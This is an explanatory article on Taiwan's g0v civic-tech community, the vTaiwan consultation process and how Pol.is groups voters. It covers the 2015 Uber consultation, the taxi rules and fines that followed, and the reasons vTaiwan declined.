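# vTaiwan, g0v and Pol.is: Taiwan's online consultations and their influence on AI governance

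## What are g0v, vTaiwan and Pol.is, and how did a consultation work?

vTaiwan (the v stands for "virtual") is a public consultation process in Taiwan. Volunteers and government ministries use it to gather opinions on a planned law or regulation, first online and then in live-streamed meetings. The volunteers come from g0v, pronounced "gov-zero", a community that builds open-source civic tools, and they set the process up with the government in the winter of 2014–2015, months after students had occupied the parliament. Its best-known tool is Pol.is, software on which people vote on one another's short statements and which groups them by how they voted. vTaiwan dealt mostly with the law of the digital economy, from crowdfunding to Uber, and in 2023 its volunteers took the same methods into a consultation on artificial intelligence.

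### g0v

In October 2012 the Taiwanese government ran a 40-second video for an economic plan whose only message was that the plan was too complicated to explain. Four programmers had entered a hackathon, a short event at which teams build software, with an idea for a shopping site. The video annoyed them, so they dropped that idea and displayed the national budget as shapes sized by spending, which visitors could rate for usefulness. According to g0v's own history of its first year, one of the four, Chia-Liang Kao, registered the domain g0v.tw, and the team spent its NT$50,000 prize on a hackathon of its own, which filled an 80-seat auditorium on 1 December 2012.

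g0v volunteers built shadow versions of government websites, which people could reach by changing the letter o in gov.tw to a zero. The shadow version of the legislature's site, ly.gov.tw, was at ly.g0v.tw. Audrey Tang, a programmer who joined a few months after g0v started, describes this in open-source terms. The volunteers "fork" a government service by copying it and developing the copy their own way, and the government can later "merge" the improvements because the volunteers give up their copyright. In Tang's first project, in January 2013, more than 30 volunteers worked overnight to turn the Ministry of Education's dictionary, which had over 160,000 entries on an ageing website, into open data and apps. The ministry's terms forbade redistribution, but after some months it accepted the volunteers' fair-use argument and began working with them.

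Kao, in slides signed clkao (2014), counted more than 20 hackathons, 1,000 contributors and 40 projects in the first two years. Nobody was in charge, and one of the community's early principles was that no individual represents g0v. *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy* (Liu and Chiang, 2024), a study for Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes a group with many centres, no legal entity and mostly unpaid members, who meet at a large hackathon every two months. This structure makes g0v hard for outsiders to take over, but it also meant that a ministry could not hire g0v and had to come and ask for its help.

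### The request of December 2014

The occasion was the Sunflower Movement, which began in March 2014 when students occupied the parliament to stop the government from hurrying through a trade agreement with China. They held it for 22 days. In the August 2016 article *vTaiwan*, Liz Barry recalls walking through the protest, where strangers with sticky notes argued over policy in the street while technical crews broadcast the discussions to the country. On the last day the students declared that they wanted to bring this kind of deliberation into homes, schools and neighbourhoods. By then, confidence in the president was barely above single digits. Barry judged that g0v, which MIT Technology Review credits with a leading role in the protests, had more credibility with the public than the cabinet did.

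Jaclyn Tsai was a minister without portfolio, a cabinet member with no ministry of her own, and had earlier been IBM's general counsel for Greater China. Her job included coordinating technology law across ministries. At a g0v hackathon in December 2014, she asked the volunteers to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. In a television interview that Barry quotes, she later said that officials kept telling her any new rule would take three to five years, and that she needed a faster way to reach everyone with a stake in it. According to the public broadcaster's news site PNN, career officials tended to avoid controversial issues because they got no reward for settling them and plenty of blame for getting them wrong. vTaiwan's volunteers wanted to give these officials some protection from blame when they made a decision.

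Tsai's programme to adapt the law to the internet had already started in June 2014, and in July she had asked every ministry to offer at least one case for public consultation. These dates come from milestones that Tang and a fellow contributor, Shu-Yang Lin, added to g0v's *vTaiwan 議題盤點* (2017), an inventory of vTaiwan's topics. The platform therefore had an agenda before its website existed, which partly explains why a process that grew out of a protest over trade with China began with company law.

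vTaiwan began in February 2015, when its site opened. Tsai had made her request in December 2014, but no consultation took place on vTaiwan until the site opened. *vTaiwan* (Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, 2018), a paper Tang co-wrote, dates the launch to 2014, while vTaiwan's working-group page gives 2015.

Tang led the volunteers in those first years, and the minutes of a March 2015 meeting list Tang simply as "g0v". In October 2016 Tang joined the government as digital minister, and later headed the new Ministry of Digital Affairs. This move has caused confusion about who ran vTaiwan. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, a case study from the non-profit behind Pol.is, names the government's digital office, PDIS, as the operator. But PDIS was set up only in 2016, according to the directory ParticipateDB, and vTaiwan had already finished several consultations by then.

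Volunteers ran the process, and the government supplied the topics and made the decisions. Tsai said that g0v volunteers set and maintained all the discussion procedures, while she made sure that ministries replied. In g0v's *vTaiwan 外媒採訪常見 QA*, a shared document of answers for foreign journalists, one volunteer lists three parties: the ministry that brought the proposal, legal editors from the government-affiliated Science and Technology Law Institute, and g0v volunteers who moderated. Another wrote there in 2019 that all members were volunteers and that no institution officially funded them. After 2016 a minister also sat in on the volunteers' Wednesday meetings, which helps explain the confusion about who ran the process.

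### The first version and the company law

The first vTaiwan ran on Discourse, ordinary forum software with topics and replies. Each ministry had its own account and agreed to answer within seven days when a moderator called on it, and one ministry could call on another in public. Under the house rules, people were asked to give reasons and to press "Like" rather than repeat a point. Barry reports that three volunteers moderated full time, even though the number of people consulted on a topic averaged only in the tens.

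The site opened with two topics, equity crowdfunding and closely held companies. A closely held company has few shareholders and restricts the sale of its shares. Taiwan's Company Act applied many rules written for large corporations to these firms. *Draft Amendment of The Company "Act Regarding Closed Corporations"* (2015), the government's notice of 6 February, proposed to let founders and investors settle more of their affairs by contract. The Science and Technology Law Institute had drafted the text with Shao Ching-ping, a law professor at National Taiwan University.

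On the evening of 12 March, some participants met officials in a live-streamed meeting. According to the minutes, vTaiwan's *虛擬世界發展法規調適線上諮詢會議* (2015), Chen Yen-liang, a law professor at National Taipei University, asked why the government wanted a new type of company when it could loosen the rules for limited companies. Taiwan had some 470,000 of these, against about 150,000 companies limited by shares. Lin Hung-chuan of the crowdfunding site FlyingV answered that investors would not put money into a limited company. Lin also asked whether the ministry could relax some of its own administrative rulings that year, before the law was changed. An official said that this might disrupt existing companies, and later that the ministry was bound by the wording of the Company Act. A lawyer replied that the restriction on shares with multiple votes came from the ministry's own ruling.

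The legislature passed the amendment on 15 June 2015, and it took effect on 4 September, according to *閉鎖性股份有限公司運用概況之實證研究* (蕭, 2022), an empirical study that counts 3,397 closely held companies founded since. Barry dates the law to 1 May, which is too early because the bill only left the cabinet that month. The law, as printed in the presidential office's gazette of 1 July 2015, caps these companies at 50 shareholders, lets founders pay for shares with technology or labour as well as cash, and allows the companies to raise money on licensed crowdfunding platforms, which were the other opening topic.

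It took four and a half months to get from website to statute, which is fast by the standard that Tsai complained of. Participation was modest, with about 200 suggestions, about 20 people meeting face to face and about 2,000 watching the stream. The British innovation foundation Nesta calls the result a "crowdsourced bill", which seems too strong because specialists drafted the text before the forum opened. The participants' influence is clearer in the crowdfunding regulation of April 2015, where the regulator used online suggestions to set the threshold for the sums raised.

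Not everyone agreed about the company law either. Late in the meeting, Chen was still warning that a very flexible system would be too complicated for start-ups to use. vTaiwan aimed for "rough consensus", a term used by the engineers who write internet standards for a result that participants can live with, reached without a formal majority vote. The volunteers also tried the engineers' practice of humming to signal support, which lets a chair gauge opinion without counting hands.

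### The stages of a consultation

By 2016 the volunteers had divided the process into four stages, which they call proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. The order was flexible, and a topic could go back a stage.

Anyone who attended the weekly open meeting could make a proposal, though in the early years most proposals came from ministries. Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021), an entry in an online encyclopedia of participation methods, stresses that a proposal went ahead only if a government body agreed to take it on and a vTaiwan facilitator adopted it. The legal editors then rewrote the material in plain language, the ministry checked that it was still correct, and the volunteers put it online.

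Opinion gathering lasted about a month. The organisers published the background documents with a glossary and used questionnaires to ask respondents who else should be involved, adding to the list of stakeholders as they went. When someone posted a question on the forum, a moderator gave a procedural reply within 24 hours, and the ministry or the editors gave a substantive answer within seven days. Participants also voted on Pol.is during this stage. At the end, the organisers published the raw results and a report identifying the statements most people accepted and those that divided them. The report set the agenda for the meeting that followed.

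Tsai described that meeting as a fallback for topics that had not reached consensus online, but it later became a regular stage of the process. Officials, scholars, industry representatives and active online participants met with facilitators from civil society and the government, while viewers of the live stream asked questions by chat. A facilitator began by summarizing the discussion so far, then tried to lead the group from facts to feelings, then interpretations, and finally decisions. Volunteers posted a full transcript two or three hours later.

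In the last stage, participants and officials identified the points of rough consensus and turned them into a guideline, a regulation or a bill. Under the original rules, a working group wrote recommendations, the ministry answered within seven days and published a first draft, and the group met again to comment on it. The ministry alone decided whether to revise the draft again. As of 2017, the government had written the final draft in every case that went to the legislature, though vTaiwan's rules did not require this.

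Barry writes that Tsai offered the hackathon "binding consultation", in which government decisions would be tied to the will expressed on the platform. The commitment in practice was weaker. According to notes in vTaiwan's code repository, agencies had to compile all the opinions, state which ones they had adopted, and explain why they could not yet carry out the others. Barry likewise writes that in the final stage the government either acts on the points of consensus or explains point by point why it cannot. This duty to respond rested on the minister's authority rather than on any statute.

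### Pol.is from the participant's side

Pol.is came to vTaiwan after Kao had the quarrelling organisers of an open-source conference try it. It showed them where the opposing camps agreed. vTaiwan's volunteers first used it for a consultation in July 2015, on Uber.

A participant sees one short statement at a time, written by another participant or by the organisers, and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants can stop whenever they like and add their own statements for others to vote on. A picture on the screen shows the groups that are forming and where the participant stands among them.

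Pol.is has no reply button. vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* (2023) quotes Tom Atlee, a writer on collective intelligence, who says the designers wanted to prevent the mutual trolling that develops in comment forums. Without replies, users can't pile onto an author or bury a statement under a thread. The opinion stage also no longer needed full-time moderators, which saved the volunteers a good deal of work. Barry says participation grew a hundredfold, but this seems too high. She gives an average of about 1,000 people per issue, including participants in a sister project, compared with tens on the old forum.

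Participants cannot reply to one another, which is a drawback because a consultation is supposed to be a conversation. Atlee responds that they do so indirectly, since someone who votes "disagree" often submits a new statement that addresses the problem with the old one, and everyone else can then vote on it.

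## How does Pol.is find agreement, and what did it find about Uber?

Pol.is forms opinion groups from votes alone and does not analyse the wording of statements, so vTaiwan could run it in Chinese without changing the software. The developers explain the method in their paper *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), using the Uber consultation as an example.

### From votes to opinion groups

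Pol.is puts the votes into a table with one row for each participant and one column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. In *Sorting a Public*, Moats and Tseng count 47,539 votes by 1,737 people on 196 statements about Uber. That is about 27 votes each, so 86% of the cells are blank. The software fills each blank with the average of that statement's votes. It also leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements.

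The next step, principal component analysis, turns this table into a flat map. It finds the direction along which participants' votes differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining difference. These become the two axes, and people who voted alike land close together. Someone who cast few votes would otherwise land near the middle, because most of their row consists of averages, so the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. For example, a participant who voted on a quarter of the statements moves out to twice the distance.

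The two-dimensional map on which Pol.is draws its groups left out more than 70% of the variation in votes in the Uber data. The first axis accounted for 22% and the second for 6.2%.

Pol.is groups participants with k-means clustering. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. Pol.is tries this with two, three, four and five groups, then picks the number that puts people closest to their own group compared with the nearest other group. Because votes keep arriving while people watch the map, Pol.is changes the number of groups displayed only after a new number has come out best four times in a row.

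### Ranking statements by agreement across groups

Once participants are grouped, the software can look for statements that every group supports. For each group, it estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement as (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of early votes from producing an extreme estimate, and a group with no votes on the statement gets one half. The software then multiplies the groups' estimates to get the statement's group-informed consensus.

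Suppose there are two groups, one of 100 people and one of 50, and everyone votes on two statements, X and Y.

| Statement | Agrees in group of 100 | Agrees in group of 50 | Overall agreement | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 15 | 70% | (91/102) × (16/52) ≈ 0.27 |
| Y | 70 | 34 | 69% | (71/102) × (35/52) ≈ 0.47 |

Statement X has slightly more support, but Y ranks well ahead because most people in both groups agree with it. A group's size barely affects the score, so a large group cannot push a statement to the top by itself. Small and colleagues present this as protection against the tyranny of the majority.

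This protection depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it had put all 150 people in one group, X would have ranked first. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 80% agreement in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so scores from different conversations are not comparable.

Participants may also prefer a different kind of summary. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) describes a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample saw summaries produced by different methods. People felt better represented by a summary based on computational social choice, the study of voting rules, than by the one from Pol.is. The web page *UberX 自用車載客* lets readers try several such rules on the Uber votes. One of them, Chamberlin–Courant, picks a set of statements so that as many people as possible agree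 with at least one. Such a rule can include a minority view that a consensus ranking would push down the list. vTaiwan wanted points that a ministry could write into a regulation, and a list of statements that most people accept may still be more useful for that, even if fewer people feel represented by it.

### The Uber consultation

vTaiwan's original procedure did not work for Uber. As Tang explained, its legitimacy rested on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing on a working group. Uber was a foreign company and could stay away, and according to Atlee, in *Real-World Examples*, at first it did. No ministry wanted to bring the topic either. The transport ministry regarded Uber's people as criminals, the economic ministry did not think Uber was an e-commerce company, and the finance ministry had never dealt with this kind of business.

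The volunteers therefore went directly to drivers and passengers. They invited groups of taxi and Uber drivers and paid for Facebook advertisements to reach people of different regions and genders. They stopped recruiting when they thought they had as many people as an opinion poll would. The participants were not a random sample, so the percentages describe only them, not the Taiwanese public. Tang later told Rashbrooke, in *Questions about Uber*, that the organisers had left out taxi associations from other cities because UberX mostly did not operate there yet. Tang thought this was partly why taxi drivers kept protesting afterwards.

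The organisers asked participants whether UberX, Uber's service with private cars, had to obey the same laws as taxi and car-rental firms. The developers of Pol.is advise against yes-or-no questions like this one because they tend to produce conversations with little variety. Moats and Tseng suggest that the organisers could have asked how Uber should be regulated, if at all.

On 30 June 2015, about two weeks before voting opened, a moderator entered the first ten seed statements. Three were about the voter, such as "I am a taxi driver". The others included proposals that Uber drivers have insurance, that Uber pay tax where it operates, that its cars carry clear markings and that drivers be free to work for several companies.

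Moats and Tseng obtained the votes for each day of the consultation, and a data scientist at the company behind Pol.is recomputed the opinion groups for them. There were four groups on 15 July, three on 16 July, and two from 17 July until voting ended in mid-August. Atlee writes that the original four were taxi drivers, Uber drivers and the passengers of each. This seems wrong, because Pol.is groups people by their votes, and Moats and Tseng could not tell what the people in each of the four groups had in common.

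Accounts differ on how many people took part, but the best figure for the online vote is 1,737, the number of people who voted, according to the vote data. Small and colleagues round this to "close to 2,000" and analyse the 1,238 who cast at least seven votes. Uber's own analysis of the results counts over 30,000 "interactions", which cannot be people. Atlee gives 4,500 people but doesn't explain what the figure covers. It isn't the number of voters, and adding the 1,875 people who watched the later meeting online would bring the total only to about 3,600.

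The accounts also differ on which side was larger. MIT Technology Review reports that within a few days the anti-Uber group was about twice the size of the pro-Uber one. *g0v* (唐, 2015), a set of slides by Tang, shows the reverse, with 45% against Uber and 54% for it, and later 43% and 56%. Moats and Tseng's data may explain the difference. The anti-Uber group seemed larger on the third day, but the pro-Uber group was larger at the end, so the magazine's description may fit the first days but does not fit the result.

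For the meeting that followed, the organisers used a simpler rule than group-informed consensus and put forward statements with at least 80% agreement overall. Tang reasoned that this required roughly all of the larger group and half of the smaller one. If both groups voted at the same rate, their sizes (56% and 43%) meant that a statement could not reach 80% unless more than half of the smaller group agreed.

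Uber's analysis gives the votes behind some of the most popular statements:

- 92% of 555 voters wanted UberX cars to carry passenger liability insurance.
- 86% of 429 voters wanted fair rules for transport that did not protect vested interests.
- 95% of 233 voters wanted the government to use the challenge from Uber to improve the supervision and rating of taxis, so that taxi drivers and passengers would get the same quality of service.

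The six suggestions on Tang's slides also included registering private passenger cars, displaying the registration and the driver's details inside the car, and letting drivers join several fleets. Small and colleagues call the statement about improving taxis an outstanding example of consensus and write that nearly everyone agreed with it, but only about one participant in eight had voted on it.

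### Did the software draw the two sides together?

According to MIT Technology Review, once the two groups had formed, members of each tried to win more support by writing statements on matters everyone cared about, and they refined these statements until the groups reached a consensus.

The votes do not support this. The two groups remained at the end, and they still disagreed about whether Uber should be allowed to operate. In Uber's analysis, 81% of people who had used the service agreed that its existing protections were sufficient and that it should be allowed onto the market, compared with 34% of people who had not used it. The moderator's ten opening statements also already covered some of the subjects on which the groups agreed, including insurance, tax, visible identification and the freedom to join several fleets.

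Also, few people are likely to have stayed long enough to change their minds. Gelauff analysed 119 Pol.is conversations with at least 100 participants and found that only about 8.5% of people came back for a second session, and a typical first session lasted about four minutes. The software may miss some returning visitors, and the Uber consultation may have held people's attention better than most. But when the balance of votes shifts over a month, the most likely reason is that different people are voting on different statements.

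Broad agreement is common on Pol.is. In Gelauff's data, about 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. The Uber consultation was therefore likely to produce some popular statements, and their content matters more than their existence.

Most people who liked Uber still wanted it to insure its passengers. Small and colleagues point out that the same subjects divided people when the wording changed. For instance, the groups disagreed about whether taxi drivers had bad manners, but both thought that taxi services could improve. Pol.is showed the organisers which wording both sides could accept. This helps someone drafting a regulation, even if nobody has changed their mind.

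Moats and Tseng think the software may even have pushed people apart. On the third day, as the number of groups fell to two, participants began to post statements that simply praised Uber, such as the claim that it was better than a taxi. Criticism and more praise followed in waves. The split seems to have come slightly before the change in tone. They suspect that seeing two camps on the screen encouraged people to write for one side or the other, but accept that they cannot establish whether the split caused the change in tone or the reverse.

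Moats and Tseng's stronger point is that the camps overlapped. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked its low fares and flexible work, and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted it to follow local rules. They show this with maps that link each participant to the statements that person agreed with. The maps leave out disagreement, as they acknowledge, and this probably makes the two sides look closer than they were. However, the developers' own map, which uses all the votes, also shows people spread continuously from one group to the other. The disagreement about Uber was real, but the division into two groups was partly a product of the method.

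Gelauff's results support this reading. Pol.is looks for at least two groups, so it cannot put everyone in a single group, however much they agree. Of the 114 conversations with a reported number of groups, 85 (75%) had two. The live software starts each calculation from the result of the previous one. When Gelauff grouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups stayed the same in 70 of 112 conversations, rose in 33 and fell in 9. Gelauff does not claim that the new groupings are more correct. But if the number of groups can depend on where the calculation starts, organisers should not present "two camps" as a finding about the public without further checks.

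Moderation also had a large influence. Moderators removed statements they judged unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, leaving 98 of the nearly 200 about Uber. Moats and Tseng describe four deleted statements, three of which accused the government of failing to enforce the law. The moderator probably wrote a shorter replacement, which urged the government to suspend Uber's business and added that citizens need not give their opinions. It received more "disagree" votes than any other statement. This result is hard to interpret because the statement contains two claims, and a participant who disagreed could have been defending either Uber or the consultation.

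One possible influence can be ruled out. Today Pol.is shows some statements more often than others, in proportion to this priority:

priority = [(1 − p) × (1 + E) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of votes on the statement, *a* and *p* are the smoothed shares of agree and pass votes, and *E* measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. The last term favours new statements. Because *a* counts only agreement, popular statements get much more exposure than unpopular ones. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement with which everyone agrees has 121 times the priority of one with which everyone disagrees, if they are otherwise equal. This could make a conversation look more harmonious to the people taking part in it. But Pol.is chose statements with equal probability until January 2018, and Small and colleagues confirm that there was no weighting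 when people voted on Uber in 2015. (A bug made the order uniform again between March 2025 and July 2026.)

### The meeting of 27 August

Even when a statement won agreement, the parties still had to work out what it meant. On 27 August 2015 the minister, Jaclyn Tsai, and officials from three ministries met Uber, the fleet company Taiwan Taxi, the Taipei taxi association and several academics in a live-streamed session. According to the transcript on archive.tw (2015), the facilitator presented six joint recommendations and noted that some contradicted one another. The facilitator added that "vested interests" in the statement about fair rules did not necessarily refer to taxis.

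Each side found support in the results. Uber's manager in Taipei said that 80–90% of participants in both groups wanted new regulations, and argued that the existing ones did not fit people who shared a private car in their spare time. A rental company, for example, needed NT$5 million in capital and ten new cars. The transport ministry, speaking before Uber, had argued that Uber was a transport business because it set the prices and trained and dispatched the drivers. It also said that Taiwan's cities already had too many taxis and that their drivers earned only a little over NT$20,000 on average. Taiwan Taxi complained that the law tied its fares to the meter while Uber could raise prices at busy times.

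Insurance, the subject of one of the most popular statements, caused the sharpest exchange. In its presentation, Uber promised NT$20 million of cover for passengers and third parties. One participant asked which company had issued the policy and whether he could see it. Uber's representatives did not name the insurer. They said it was an international policy that would pay when the driver's own insurance ran out, and that nobody had claimed on it so far. The participant complained of being treated like an idiot. Later in the meeting, Uber's lawyer said the company would give the policy to the minister's office for review.

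The lawyer also agreed that professional licences and police checks for drivers were not the main obstacle, and that the rules on vehicles were harder for Uber to meet. The head of the Taipei taxi association offered to supply Uber with legal taxis, though he objected to its 20% commission. Taiwan Taxi said it could match Uber's service if the government let it charge more for better cars. Atlee lists these offers among the concessions the consultation produced, along with a promise from Uber to pay for permits and transport taxes wherever the government legalised UberX.

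Most of the offers depended on someone else acting first, and none was binding. The facilitator said during the meeting that it was still part of "stage zero", the collection of opinions. Tang later summed up the consensus as a demand that Uber pay taxes, display its registration and provide proof of insurance, and said UberX had not yet done so.

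## What did the consultations change, and why did vTaiwan lose its place in government?

Uber is now a taxi operator in Taiwan and has to follow some of the rules that participants agreed on in 2015. This change took four years, and the government relied mainly on fines to bring it about.

### Uber after the consultation

On 25 October 2016, fourteen months after the live-streamed meeting, the transport ministry released rules for a new kind of taxi, the "multi-purpose" or "diversified" taxi. Customers have to book it rather than hail it in the street, and it may be any colour except taxi yellow. The Taipei Times (2016) reported that its fares could not be lower than those of ordinary taxis. The ministry also said it would keep cracking down on Uber's unlicensed cars and raise the fines.

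Uber did not join the scheme. In November it urged President Tsai Ing-wen to let the public decide whether it wanted the service, according to Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016). On 16 December the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, the highest in the world for such services. Uber called this a "rushed decision, taken without consultation" (Fortune, 2016). None of the popular statements in the 2015 consultation had asked for such fines.

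The higher fines took effect on 6 January 2017. Within a month they exceeded NT$1 billion, and Uber suspended its service on 10 February, according to the AmCham Taiwan magazine article *Uber Runs Out of Gas in Taiwan* (2017). In March the authorities froze the company's bank deposits and seized its office equipment over an unpaid tax bill of NT$51.24 million.

Uber returned to Taipei on 13 April, this time through licensed rental-car companies (Toh, 2017, *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension*). Rental companies were allowed to supply a driver with the car, and according to Auto Rental News, Uber successfully argued that this made the service legal.

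The ministry closed this route two years later. On 6 June 2019 it added Article 103-1, soon known as the "Uber clause", to the transport regulations. Rental customers now had to pay by the hour or the day, which ruled out ordinary short trips. The ministry's proposal would also have required cars to return to a garage between trips, and Uber had objected that it was designed to protect the taxi industry. According to Taiwan News, Uber announced on 1 October that it would move to the multi-purpose taxi scheme after all.

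Many Uber drivers were not ready. The ministry put off enforcement until 1 December, explaining in the official gazette that the taxi licensing exams could not convert them all in time. According to figures from a drivers' alliance in the Taipei Times (2019), 7,000 to 8,000 of about 12,000 Uber drivers had obtained a taxi certificate by late November, but only 2,000 to 3,000 of these also had taxi plates. The ministry made one change that suited Uber, letting multi-purpose taxis tell passengers the fare in advance through an app. The public broadcaster PTS described the adjustment as "done for Uber".

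*Uber expands ride-hailing reach across Taiwan as trips and local demand rise* (Liu, 2026) reports that Uber and its partner fleets were operating in 19 counties and cities in July 2026. That month the company again faced a possible fine, because the Taipei city government said its plan to offer free motorcycle rides in one district would break the law. *Uber今起試辦機車載客 北市府示警「絕不寬貸」* (鄭, 2026) gives the maximum fine for the platform as NT$25 million, the same as in 2017.

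### How much credit does the consultation deserve?

Several points agreed in 2015 are recognisable in the 2016 taxi rules, which the ministry set out in a comparison of the old and new articles.

| Point agreed in 2015 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Passenger liability insurance | Operators must provide at least the minimum cover that applies to taxi service companies |
| Better rating of taxis | Customers see a driver's ratings before booking and can rate the ride, but only in multi-purpose taxis |
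| Driver's details on display | Customers see the driver's taxi registration and the car's number plate before booking |
| Uber pays tax | The authorities pursued Uber for unpaid tax in 2017 |
| Registration of private passenger cars | Not adopted: drivers need a taxi registration and taxi plates |
| Freedom to join several fleets | Not adopted in 2016: operators may not list a car that is on another operator's list |

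MIT Technology Review writes that the talks led the government to adopt new regulations along the lines vTaiwan had produced. The overlap partly supports this, but the ministry's explanation of the rules does not mention vTaiwan. It gives other reasons, including new customers for the taxi industry, transport for elderly and disabled people, tourism and rural areas. Officials could also have copied ratings and fare estimates from Uber's app, where both were familiar features.

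The ministry did not change its position on the main dispute. It treated Uber as a transport business in 2015, and in December 2016 one of its specialists told the Taipei Times (2016) that Uber should use licensed taxi drivers and that the government should not write new laws for internet platforms. The ministry adopted the points compatible with this position and left out the two that would have helped people drive their own cars for Uber part-time.

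Enforcement explains Uber's behaviour better than the consultation does. The company stopped when the fines rose, returned using rental cars, and joined the taxi scheme three years after it opened, when the rental route was closing. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped set up vTaiwan, blamed pressure from taxi dispatch companies and said the government "chose to kill [Uber] off".

The consultation may still have made the taxi rules more flexible than they would otherwise have been. In an interview on archive.tw, Tang argues that people in rural areas benefited too, because carers can now form co-operatives that use an app to take elderly villagers to hospital or pick up tourists for extra income. Such co-operatives had been illegal for the same reason as Uber.

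### The alcohol bill and the fintech sandbox

Around 2011 the finance ministry decided to legalise online sales of alcohol. It held talks with merchants, e-commerce platforms and social groups, who worried that children could easily buy alcohol online, but by late 2015 the talks had made no progress. According to MIT Technology Review, the question went to vTaiwan in March 2016, where about 450 people proposed solutions and voted on them. Within weeks they had recommended that only a handful of platforms and distributors should sell alcohol online, and that customers should pay by credit card and collect their purchases from convenience stores. By late April the government had sent parliament a draft bill based on these suggestions.

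Colin Megill, a co-founder of Pol.is, says that the two sides had never been able to engage with each other's ideas before, and that each turned out to be willing to give the other most of what it wanted. Megill has an interest in the software's success. Still, the consultation produced a bill in two months, after about four years of talks had produced no rules.

Then Tsai Ing-wen's government took office and withdrew every bill awaiting approval. Observers thought the new president wanted to set her agenda apart from her predecessor's. The alcohol bill was therefore withdrawn along with the others, not because of its content, and the new government did not revive it. The 2015 company law had gone through the same consultation process and passed, helped by a minister who wanted it and a government with time left in office.

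vTaiwan's discussions later contributed to a law that created a "fintech sandbox", in which companies can test financial technology on a small scale without meeting all of Taiwan's usual financial rules. Tang thought vTaiwan suited subjects like this, which were new and had few early adopters.

### The figures of 26 laws and 200,000 participants

According to vTaiwan's website in August 2018, 26 cases had gone through the process and 80% of them (about 21) had led to "decisive government action". That phrase could include a guideline, or a bill that parliament never passed.

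Later texts described the cases as laws, although Data Stewards' *A hundred places where governments are using tech to crowdsource policy* still refers to 26 national issues that people had discussed. In January 2020, Dane Gambrell of the Governance Lab, a research group at New York University, told Tang that the group regularly cited "26 pieces of legislation" and asked if the number had changed. In the transcript on archive.tw, Tang answers that it had not, although a few had moved from draft to law. Tang did not correct the wording, but the answer implies that some of the 26 had been only drafts. The lab's director, Beth Noveck, also writes in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* that over 200,000 people helped craft 26 pieces of national legislation.

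"Cases" is a safer word than "laws" because the 2015 crowdfunding consultation produced a regulation and the alcohol bill never passed. In *Online participation. A three-dimensional approach to study digital political platforms*, Li Vigni (2026) counts 28 cases and repeats the official figure of 80%.

The figure of 200,000 participants is even more doubtful. MIT Technology Review used it for people who had taken part in a discussion, and the Computational Democracy Project gives it as vTaiwan's size, but according to Participedia it was the number of people on vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020. With 26 cases, 200,000 participants would average about 7,700 per case. The Uber consultation, the most famous, had 1,737 voters, and the one on alcohol had about 450. Barry's average of roughly 1,000 people per issue would give a total of about 26,000, so the mailing list is the more believable explanation.

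### Why vTaiwan declined

Hsu called vTaiwan "a tiger without teeth" because the government did not have to act on its results. He later said that legislators did not take it seriously for this reason, and that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the results were not binding in 2015 either, when the company law passed. The process was also fragile because it depended on one minister, Jaclyn Tsai, who was making sure at that time that ministries replied. Chen's thesis *Taiwan's E-Participation in Public Policy*, based on documents and interviews, found that respect for the minister responsible was part of the reason participants were willing to take part and reached agreement easily.

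A government that is not legally required to give a consultation weight can still choose to, as Barcelona does. Spanish law does not allow the city to make the results of its platform, Decidim, legally binding. According to Li Vigni, the city gives a reason for accepting or rejecting each proposal and records where it used the ones it accepted. The council says it has approved more than 70% of citizens' projects, though the figure includes some that were already in the mayor's programme.

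Taiwan's ruling party seems to have had little interest in vTaiwan. Karen Yu, one of its legislators, said in 2018 that vTaiwan was "not a huge priority" and had at times come "close to death".

Chia-Liang Kao, a g0v co-founder, thought the government had made vTaiwan too marginal by limiting it to digital topics. He wanted it to take on pension and labour reform, which mattered to far more people and could have earned the process some credibility. He warned that if the government ignored vTaiwan's recommendations, people would see it as "openwashing", a pretence of transparency. Kao's proposal was risky because vTaiwan's users were mostly people comfortable with technology. A few hundred of them could plausibly discuss online sales, but they would have been a poor guide to what pensioners would accept.

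The volunteers also drifted away. Peter Cui, a vTaiwan contributor, writes in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance* that after 2019 the project lost members, the government chose other ways to consult the public, and the pandemic made matters worse. Activity stopped until contributors relaunched vTaiwan in 2023. (Cui also dates the Uber consultation to 2019, probably by confusing it with the Uber clause.)

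Li Vigni puts more weight on Tang's departure. Tang coordinated vTaiwan from inside the government until 2022, and nobody took over the role. But according to Cui, vTaiwan had already stopped by then. The lack of a successor therefore better explains why the relaunched project did not regain its place in government than why vTaiwan originally declined.

### Join

The government also consulted the public through Join, a platform it opened in 2015 and ran itself. Anyone legally registered in Taiwan can post a proposal. If 5,000 people support it, the responsible agencies must discuss it and explain why they accept or reject each point. Civil servants called participation officers support the petitioners and guide the discussion. According to the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, 289 of the 13,853 proposals made by June 2022, or about 2%, had reached the threshold.

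One successful proposal came from a group of businesswomen who wanted to sell menstrual cups, which Taiwan had restricted. They gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks, and the authorities approved it in March 2017.

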